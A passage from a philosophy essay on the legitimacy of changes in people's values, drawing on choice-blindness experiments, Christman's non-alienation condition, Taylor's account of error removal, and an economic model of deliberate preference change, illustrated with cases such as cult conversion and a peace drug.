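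Strandberg and his colleagues also report that giving reasons strengthened the effect. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who had explained it moved about 10 points further than those who had only confirmed it. This is only suggestive, because the group that gave reasons also corrected somewhat more of the changes, so those who still accepted them may have had weaker opinions. Across all altered answers, accepted or not, giving reasons made no clear difference. People who talked longer about an accepted answer also did not shift significantly more.

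### Replications and doubts

An independent team, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), found the same blindness in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports two experiments run shortly before the second round of the 2015 presidential election, one online and one on the streets of Buenos Aires, where trained magicians posed as researchers. At the end, the researchers told participants that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. Such feedback had changed voting intentions in an earlier Swedish study, but it had no clear effect in Argentina. Online participants were also less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they didn't ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. However, the altered answers were all close to the middle of the scale, and people may simply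 feel less confident about lukewarm opinions.

In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) tried the method in New York before the 2016 presidential election. They asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on twelve traits, such as experience and courage, and secretly moved many of their ratings towards the middle. When participants saw that their overall score was now mostly "open-minded", 94% of them explained why. One, for example, said that it was important to be open-minded at this point. But they rated the two candidates' competence no more evenly than people whose answers were not altered.

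| Study | People with altered answers | Altered answers accepted | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | 160 | 53% | Not measured |
| Strandberg and colleagues (2018), first experiment | 140 | 52% | Shift of 13 points the same day, 5 after a week |
| Second experiment | 232 | 50% | Shift of 12 points the same day, 7 after a week |
| Rieznik and colleagues, face to face | 56 | 60% | Nobody switched candidate |
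| Online experiment | 2,472 | 55% | 5% changed their voting intention, against 3.9% with unaltered answers |
| Strandberg and colleagues (2020), first study | 69 | 88% of those discussed | No difference in ratings of competence |

More recently, *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to religious attitudes. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of detection in participants' pupils and behaviour, and concluded that many of them do detect the switch. Some may notice it and say nothing, while others may remember their choice too faintly to object. Politeness could explain why someone defends a switched answer in front of a researcher, but it less naturally explains why her answers on a paper survey would still be different a week later.

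### What the switched answers show

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, discuss people who defend a choice they did not make. In their example, Helena chooses a blue dress because it is bright, but the shop assistant packs a grey one by mistake. At home she tells her flatmate that she chose the grey dress because it is more elegant. She may be wrong about what she prefers, or her preference may have changed without her noticing. They think the second interpretation deserves more attention, particularly for moral and political opinions. If Helena's preference has changed, her reasons are sincere, and she would choose the grey dress if she went back to the shop.

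On that interpretation, the change only partly bypasses her reasoning. Nobody gave her a reason to prefer grey, but once she believed she had chosen it, she found one for herself. People may be able to do this even when they know the position isn't theirs. In *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, 39 laboratories asked some of their 4,898 participants to write essays against their own opinions. The classic theory predicts that people's opinions will change more if they feel free to refuse. According to *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, from the Association for Psychological Science, opinions changed whether or not people acted by choice.

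Most of these experiments concern policies and politicians. Someone who changes her mind about email surveillance may care as much about privacy and safety as before, and have revised only her view of how to protect them. Participants in Buenos Aires and New York also continued to support the same candidates, so the studies are weak evidence that a trick with a clipboard could change what people care about most. They are better evidence that people can argue fluently and sincerely for a view that no argument led them to. If the altruist becomes an egoist and defends egoism well, we can't infer that she changed because of the reasons she gives.

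Those reasons may still be good. Suppose a participant learns in the debriefing that she used to oppose email surveillance, and that she made up her arguments in favour of it while explaining an answer she never gave. She now has reason to reconsider the objections she has ignored all week. But she can't reject her arguments just because of how she arrived at them, any more than Beth can conclude that philosophy is a waste of time because she was brainwashed into valuing it.

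## What would make a path to new values legitimate

A change in a person's values is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new values are good. Similarly, a government's legitimacy depends on whether it gained power through, say, a fair election or a coup, rather than on how well it governs.

Suppose a man who finds jazz boring suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts for several weeks and slowly comes to love it. A woman comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make every member love it. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so if only her change seems objectionable, the reason must be how it happened. A harder case is a man with no opinion about jazz who watches videos about it because a recommendation system keeps offering them, and becomes obsessed within weeks. Nobody coerced him,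 but the company built the system to make money, and he never set out to learn about jazz. Legitimacy probably comes in degrees, and his change falls somewhere in the middle.

Philosophers and economists have proposed several conditions that could separate these cases.

### No alienation

John Christman's condition for autonomy, or self-government, concerns a person's attitude to her own history. In its original form, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

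These extra requirements matter because a thorough manipulator could remove the resistance too. Christman (1991) notes in *Autonomy and Personal History* that brainwashers could manipulate someone's entire life so coherently that all her desires fitted together. He doesn't respond by listing forbidden processes, because we can imagine someone freely wanting to form her desires by any process on the list. A man might, for example, hire a hypnotist to make him love his wife's favourite music.

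In a later essay, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman discusses a woman who remains devoted to revolutionary activities only because of a kidnapping and torture she no longer remembers. Her autonomy is in doubt if she would disavow her devotion on learning this. The test is her attitude to the devotion given its origin, rather than her attitude to the origin itself. Someone can think that her parents were too strict and still accept how she turned out. A person is alienated from a trait if she feels constrained by it, as if by an outside force, and wants to be rid of it.

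Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes Christman's 2009 version of the test. The person must be able to reflect on her values and act on them. If she reflected at length, under a variety of conditions, on how she came by a value, she must not find that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. Varying the conditions helps with a common weakness of hypothetical tests, that the answer may depend on accidents. A woman who considers her upbringing just after a quarrel with her mother may reject what she would accept a week later.

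Quante objects that it is unclear how much alienation is too much. If mild discomfort counts, hardly anyone's values will pass, but if only vehement rejection counts, the condition may be too weak. He would rather presume that a person's values are her own and ask what could defeat that presumption. This fits ordinary life, in which people seldom examine where their values came from, but we still need to know which challenges to the presumption are good.

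It may be an advantage that the reflection can be hypothetical. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, her partner may be badly shaken. Actually reflecting on one's own commitments can weaken them in a similar way.

*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) reports a bigger worry, that manipulation or oppression may taint a person's reflection as much as the desires she is reflecting on. Christman therefore excludes reflection influenced by intimidation, by drugs that prevent concentration, or by an education that leaves little opportunity to raise questions. This correctly excludes the reflection of a daughter whose parents, members of a sect, taught her to fear doubt. But the verdict in difficult cases then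 depends heavily on these exclusions, which concern the conditions a person was in rather than whether she approves of her desires.

### An error removed

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Charles Taylor (1992) argues that we can judge whether a step from one view to another is an improvement by examining the step itself, even when the two sides share no neutral standard for comparing their views. Following Alasdair MacIntyre, he says we can call the step a gain in understanding if we can tell a convincing story of progress in one direction but not in the other.

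Sometimes the later view explains difficulties that troubled people who held the earlier one. Followers of Aristotle thought that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to say what pushes a cannonball after it leaves the cannon. Under theories of inertia, continued motion needs no explanation, which removes the puzzle and shows why the Aristotelians were stuck. In other cases, the later view succeeds in a way that people who held the earlier one can't explain or dismiss. Defenders of the older science sought humanity's place in a meaningful order and cared little about controlling nature, but they couldn't account for how much control the new science gave people.

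We can also sometimes see that a step removes an error. In an example of Taylor's, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and assumes that love and resentment are incompatible. Once he sees that they aren't, he knows that he loves her. Pete screams at his parents and is arrogant towards his younger siblings because he vaguely feels that he is owed more as the eldest. When he puts this belief into words, he finds that he doesn't accept it. Like Joe, he has learned something about himself, but his values have also changed, because he now has a different view of what people in a family owe each other.

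Taylor claims only that such a step leaves someone better off than before, not that she has arrived at the truth. He also admits that reason may be unable to settle some disputes between very different cultures.

It isn't always obvious whether a step removed an error. Pete now describes his old feelings in the words his parents used to a social worker. His parents may have helped him see himself clearly, or they may have worn him down until he repeated what they said. To find out, we might ask whether, when his parents aren't there, he rejects the principle that the eldest deserves more, and whether he also rejects it when it would benefit someone else.

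### Self-direction

A change also seems more legitimate the more the person directs it herself and the more easily she can slow, stop or redirect it. The jazz learner could have given up after any concert. The cult member may have chosen to attend the first meeting, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to leave. The viewer can close his laptop whenever he likes, but a system that learns what keeps him watching makes him less likely to do so. A person can direct a change without knowing exactly what she will come to value, so the jazz learner can act on a hunch.

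The freedom to stop a process that changes her values protects a person only while she still wants to use it, and the process itself can remove that wish. Someone reading a novel that turns its readers into egoists can put it down at any page, but after enough pages she may no longer see a reason to.

People also sometimes have good reason to give up control. An addict may enter a clinic that won't release him for a month, because he knows he will beg to leave after a week. If we allow this because he chose it in advance, we let his earlier decision override his later one. If we forbid it, we take away a way to direct his own life that he may badly need.

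### A reason in the options

In *Revealed Deliberate Preference Changes*, the economists Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020) approach the question using a record of someone's choices over time. They describe each option as a list of features and assume that only some of these count for the person at a given moment. Under their principle of sufficient reason, her preferences change only if a feature starts or stops counting. For example, an employer who realises that she has been favouring men can stop counting gender. Her choices should then change wherever gender made a difference, not just for one candidate.

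Their principle of deliberation is that the employer doesn't change her mind about a feature and then change it back unless something else has changed in the meantime. If she counts gender again the next year for no new reason, she probably didn't think properly on at least one of the two occasions. If the firm has since adopted affirmative action, that is a new feature which may give her a reason to count gender again.

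Let x list an option's features, and let m contain a 1 for each feature the person counts and a 0 for each she doesn't. Multiplying the lists entry by entry gives x ∘ m, the option as she sees it. She prefers x to y when x ∘ m ranks above y ∘ m. This underlying ranking stays fixed, so her preferences can change only if m does. When she reconsiders which features to count, she decides using a second ranking, over the possible lists m.

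Preferences that change in this way can still depend on the order of learning. Boissonnet and colleagues describe two identical voters who learn the same things about two candidates in different orders and end up preferring different ones. Suppose the first candidate scores 4 for strong convictions and 1 for honesty, while the second scores 6 for convictions and −3 for honesty because he is corrupt. Suppose also that at each stage a voter can reconsider only the quality she has just learned about, and counts it only if doing so raises the score of her best option.

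One voter watches a debate first, so she counts convictions and favours the second candidate, who scores 6. She then hears that he is corrupt. If she counted honesty, her best option would be the first candidate, with a score of only 5, so she leaves honesty out and keeps her favourite. The other voter hears about the corruption first. She counts honesty because it gives her an option worth 1, when before none was worth more than 0. After the debate she counts convictions too, and favours the first candidate by 5 to 3.

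Both voters satisfy the two principles, though one of them ignores news of corruption because it is unwelcome. The principles rule out arbitrary changes of mind, but they allow wishful thinking.

### Five cases

The table applies the four conditions to the three jazz lovers, the altruist who reads the novel, and the depressed man whose medication revived his interest in his daughter's football matches.

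| Case | No alienation | Error removed | Self-direction | Reason in the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz learner | Yes | Yes, if he can say what he was missing | Yes | Yes |
| Cult member | No | No | No | Yes, judging by her choices alone |
| Viewer of recommended videos | Probably | Probably not | Partly | Yes, unless his tastes swing back and forth |
| Reader of the egoist novel | No before reading, yes afterwards | No | Yes, if she knows what it does | Yes |
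| Man treated for depression | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he consents | No |

The cult member passes the last test because the test uses only her choices. She used to pick concerts by price, but now she considers whether the music is jazz and never returns to her old way of choosing. Boissonnet and colleagues give nudges and conformism as standard examples of change without deliberation, so they would hardly call her change deliberate. But a change that someone else imposed can produce the same choices as one she reasoned her way to.

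The videos probably didn't correct any confused belief the viewer held. He saw more jazz and liked it. If he learned that the system had recommended it because jazz lovers sit through more advertisements, he might be annoyed with the company and still be happy with his new taste. Many ordinary tastes develop in much the same way. So although removing an error is a good sign that a change is legitimate, a change can be legitimate without it.

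The two versions of Christman's condition lead to different conclusions in the case of the novel. The altruist would resist the process if she thought about it before or during her conversion, so she fails the 1991 version. If she later reflects on her history as an egoist and doesn't feel alienated, she passes the 2009 version.

The novel fails Taylor's standard because each side can explain the other's view as a mistake. The egoist thinks she used to live by an ideal she had taken from others. The altruist thinks the novel flattered a selfishness she had kept in check. We could test the egoist's story by putting it to the altruist before she reads the book. Pete gave up his principle when he recognised that he held it. But if the altruist replies that she did get her ideal from her grandmother, and that her grandmother was right, the egoist has not shown that the altruist was confused.

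With medication, the tests disagree in the opposite way. Before the man fell ill, his daughter's enjoyment of the matches counted for him. It stopped counting while he was ill and counted again after treatment, although nothing about the matches had changed. This breaks the principle of deliberation. But once he is well, he can explain why everything seemed pointless, as Taylor's standard requires. One of Taylor's examples is a man who sees a pink elephant, rubs his eyes and looks again. Rubbing his eyes isn't reasoning, but it gives him good grounds to trust the second look. Treating the ill man without his consent would also fail the test of self-direction, though his recovery might be just as welcome.

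The right standard may also depend on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults should count as having, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody fully achieves. A low standard seems right for deciding whether the viewer's friends should interfere, and he meets it. He has good reason to apply a stricter one when deciding whether to leave his job and open a jazz club.

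### Approval before, during and after

Most of these conditions rely at some point on a person's approval, so it matters when she gives it. Requiring approval in advance would protect the altruist in the novel. But it would also have prevented the young landowner from growing generous, since he made his wife promise to stop him.

Approval during the change is the hardest to interpret, though it seems a natural compromise because the person knows something of the new values and still has some of the old. After a month in the cult, the woman may want to stay partly because she has begun to enjoy the music and partly because she is exhausted and afraid. Approval afterwards is the easiest to get, because many processes that change people's values also lead them to approve of the change.

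People who sign advance directives actually make this choice. Suppose a woman writes that she wants no treatment for infections if she develops severe dementia. Ten years later she has dementia and pneumonia, but until last week she spent contented afternoons in the garden. Philosophers usually see a conflict here between respecting her autonomy and doing what is good for her. *Advance Directives: The Principle of Determining Authenticity* instead proposes a single principle, adapted from Christman's account of non-alienation. Any such approach faces the difficulty that she may no longer be able to reflect on her life as a whole. If we consult only her earlier self, who could, her present self has no say. If we ask what her present self would think if she could reflect, we have to decide how much of her earlier outlook to give back to her.

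Requiring approval at all three times would exclude most manipulation, but it would also let any earlier self veto an improvement she couldn't yet appreciate. It may be better to ask for advance approval of the process without saying where it leads. People accept elections in this way before they know who will win. The altruist could ask whether she would think it fair to change an egoist's mind with an equally skilful novel about generosity. If she would, she can't object to the method only when it works against her. But she may reasonably want to read both novels, so that each view gets a hearing.

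### Approval in small steps

Suppose a young doctor's concern for strangers starts at 1 on some scale. Every few years she takes a slightly better post among colleagues who care a little less about strangers. Each time she foresees that the move will cost her a tenth of her remaining concern, and she thinks the post is worth it. She would refuse any single move that cost her more than half. After n moves, her concern is

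0.9ⁿ,

which is 0.53 after six moves and 0.48 after seven. She has approved of every move and could have stopped at any time, yet she has ended up below 0.5, the lowest level that her first self would have tolerated.

Her preferences are consistent at any one time, but after each change she measures the next loss from her new position. At 0.48, she would tolerate falling to 0.24. She may look back on the young doctor she was as touching but rather exhausting, and approve of each change and of the whole series.

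We could try to prevent this by letting her first self set a limit, by capping the total change, or by telling her at the start where the path leads. To see the drawbacks of these repairs, compare her with a slaveholder's son who begins by giving enslaved people's interests a tenth of the weight he gives his own. Each of his successive selves accepts a 10% increase in that weight, up to full equality, but his first self would never accept a weight above 0.2. In the table, each of them takes 25 steps unless a repair stops them earlier.

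| Repair | Doctor ends at | Slaveholder's son ends at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 |
| Limit set by the first self | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Total change of no more than 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Foresight of the end | 1 | 0.1 |

A limit set by the first self preserves most of the doctor's concern, but also most of the son's prejudice. The cap doesn't depend on what the son approves of at the start, so it lets him move further toward equality, though he still stops well short of it. Its effect also depends on how we measure change. If a person's concern could at most halve or double, the son would again stop at 0.19.

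Requiring foresight prevents the most loss, but also the most progress. If the son learns at the outset that he will come to regard enslaved people as his equals, he will refuse to take the first step. We could also tell him the reasons that will persuade him, but if he understands them well enough to approve of his future values, he has already changed his mind. If he doesn't, he has little basis for judging them.

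A milder repair is to treat the limit as a point to pause. When the doctor's concern approaches 0.5, she could review all the changes so far with an old friend who never changed jobs. This would not block progress, but it would protect her only if she was still willing to listen to the friend.

Taylor's condition suggests a different way to distinguish the son from the doctor. The son may have told himself that enslaved people feel less than he does, or that they are content. If he gives up each excuse because he examines it and finds it mistaken, his steps remove errors, while the doctor's steps don't obviously remove any.

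Taylor describes a similar change in attitudes to punishment. In 1757, a crowd in Paris watched executioners torture a man to death for stabbing the king, a crime that counted as parricide. The spectators already thought pain was bad, but many also believed a horrible crime required a horrible punishment to restore the order of the world. Without that belief, the fact that pain is bad counts for much more. A spectator might have disliked the gentler society that resulted, but he already accepted one of the main reasons for it.

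Asking what each step corrected is therefore better than limiting how far a person's values may change. But it won't decide every case. The doctor might say she has overcome a naive belief that she was responsible for everyone, and it would take some argument to find out whether she ever believed that.

### A pill for peace

Suppose a chemist could secretly put a drug in the water supply that would make everyone in the world peaceful. Nobody else would direct the change or be able to stop it. If legitimacy requires self-direction, he must not do it, even though the drug would end war. It may seem absurd to let wars continue for the sake of a good procedure.

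Someone who values legitimacy can reply that it needn't override everything else. A passer-by may break a window to reach a child in a burning house, though he would normally have no right to. But many people are as sure of their cause as the chemist is. Suppose only one in ten people with such a drug is right about what the world needs. If all ten used theirs, the one success would have to do more than nine times as much good as the average failure did harm for the overall result to be good. A rule against secretly changing people's values protects us from the other nine, and the chemist can't exempt himself just because he feels certain.

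The chemist might claim that everyone would approve after ideal reflection, but the leader of the cult could make the same claim about jazz. If the chemist's claim were true, it would count strongly in his favour. But he would have to know that it was true, and there may be no definite fact to know if reflection can lead the same person to different values.

He could offer the pill openly instead. Those who took it first would be vulnerable to those who hadn't, so people might agree to take it only if everyone else did, much as countries agree to disarm together. An antidote would let them change their minds. This arrangement would be legitimate, but the people most eager to fight would be the least likely to sign, so more people might die if he insisted on legitimacy.

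### Legitimate paths to terrible values

A legitimate path can also lead to bad values. A man might read widely, argue with his critics, be free to stop whenever he likes, and still conclude that the weak deserve no help. He might feel no discomfort when he considers how he came to think so. He may then satisfy every condition except Taylor's, and perhaps that one too, if his former kindness rested on some confusion.

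A review of Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions a military code of honour that demands unconditional obedience to superiors. On some theories, such a code is incompatible with autonomy, even if an officer wholeheartedly affirms it after long reflection. Christman rejects these theories because they judge values independently of what the person herself thinks. The reviewer doubts that Christman can reject them, rely on hypothetical reflection, and still plausibly make a person's standing in political deliberation depend on her autonomy.

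Taylor gives some reason to hope that few clean paths lead to atrocities. He points out that the Nazis didn't openly reject the ban on murder. They claimed that their victims were not fully human, had committed terrible crimes or were a mortal danger, and these excuses fail when examined. But people need fewer excuses for indifference than for murder, since the man who refuses to help the weak can admit that they are human, innocent and in pain.

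The more basic reply is that a legitimate change needn't be a good one, just as a fair election can bring a bad government to power. Legitimacy matters more for how other people may respond to the change. They can argue with the man, refuse to work with him and prevent him from hurting anyone, but they shouldn't secretly drug him to make him kind. The cult member's friends may go further and get her away from the cult, because its methods have damaged her ability to leave, but it would still be odd for them to hire a hypnotist to remove her taste for jazz.

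If an altruist would become an egoist by a legitimate path, it follows at most that the change would not make her a victim. A realist may go further and treat the path's legitimacy as evidence for the new values, if people who correct their errors and hear both sides are more likely to find out what is valuable. An anti-realist can't, but she may still care about legitimacy because she wants to shape her own life. That wish is one of her present values, though, and the egoist she would become may not share it.
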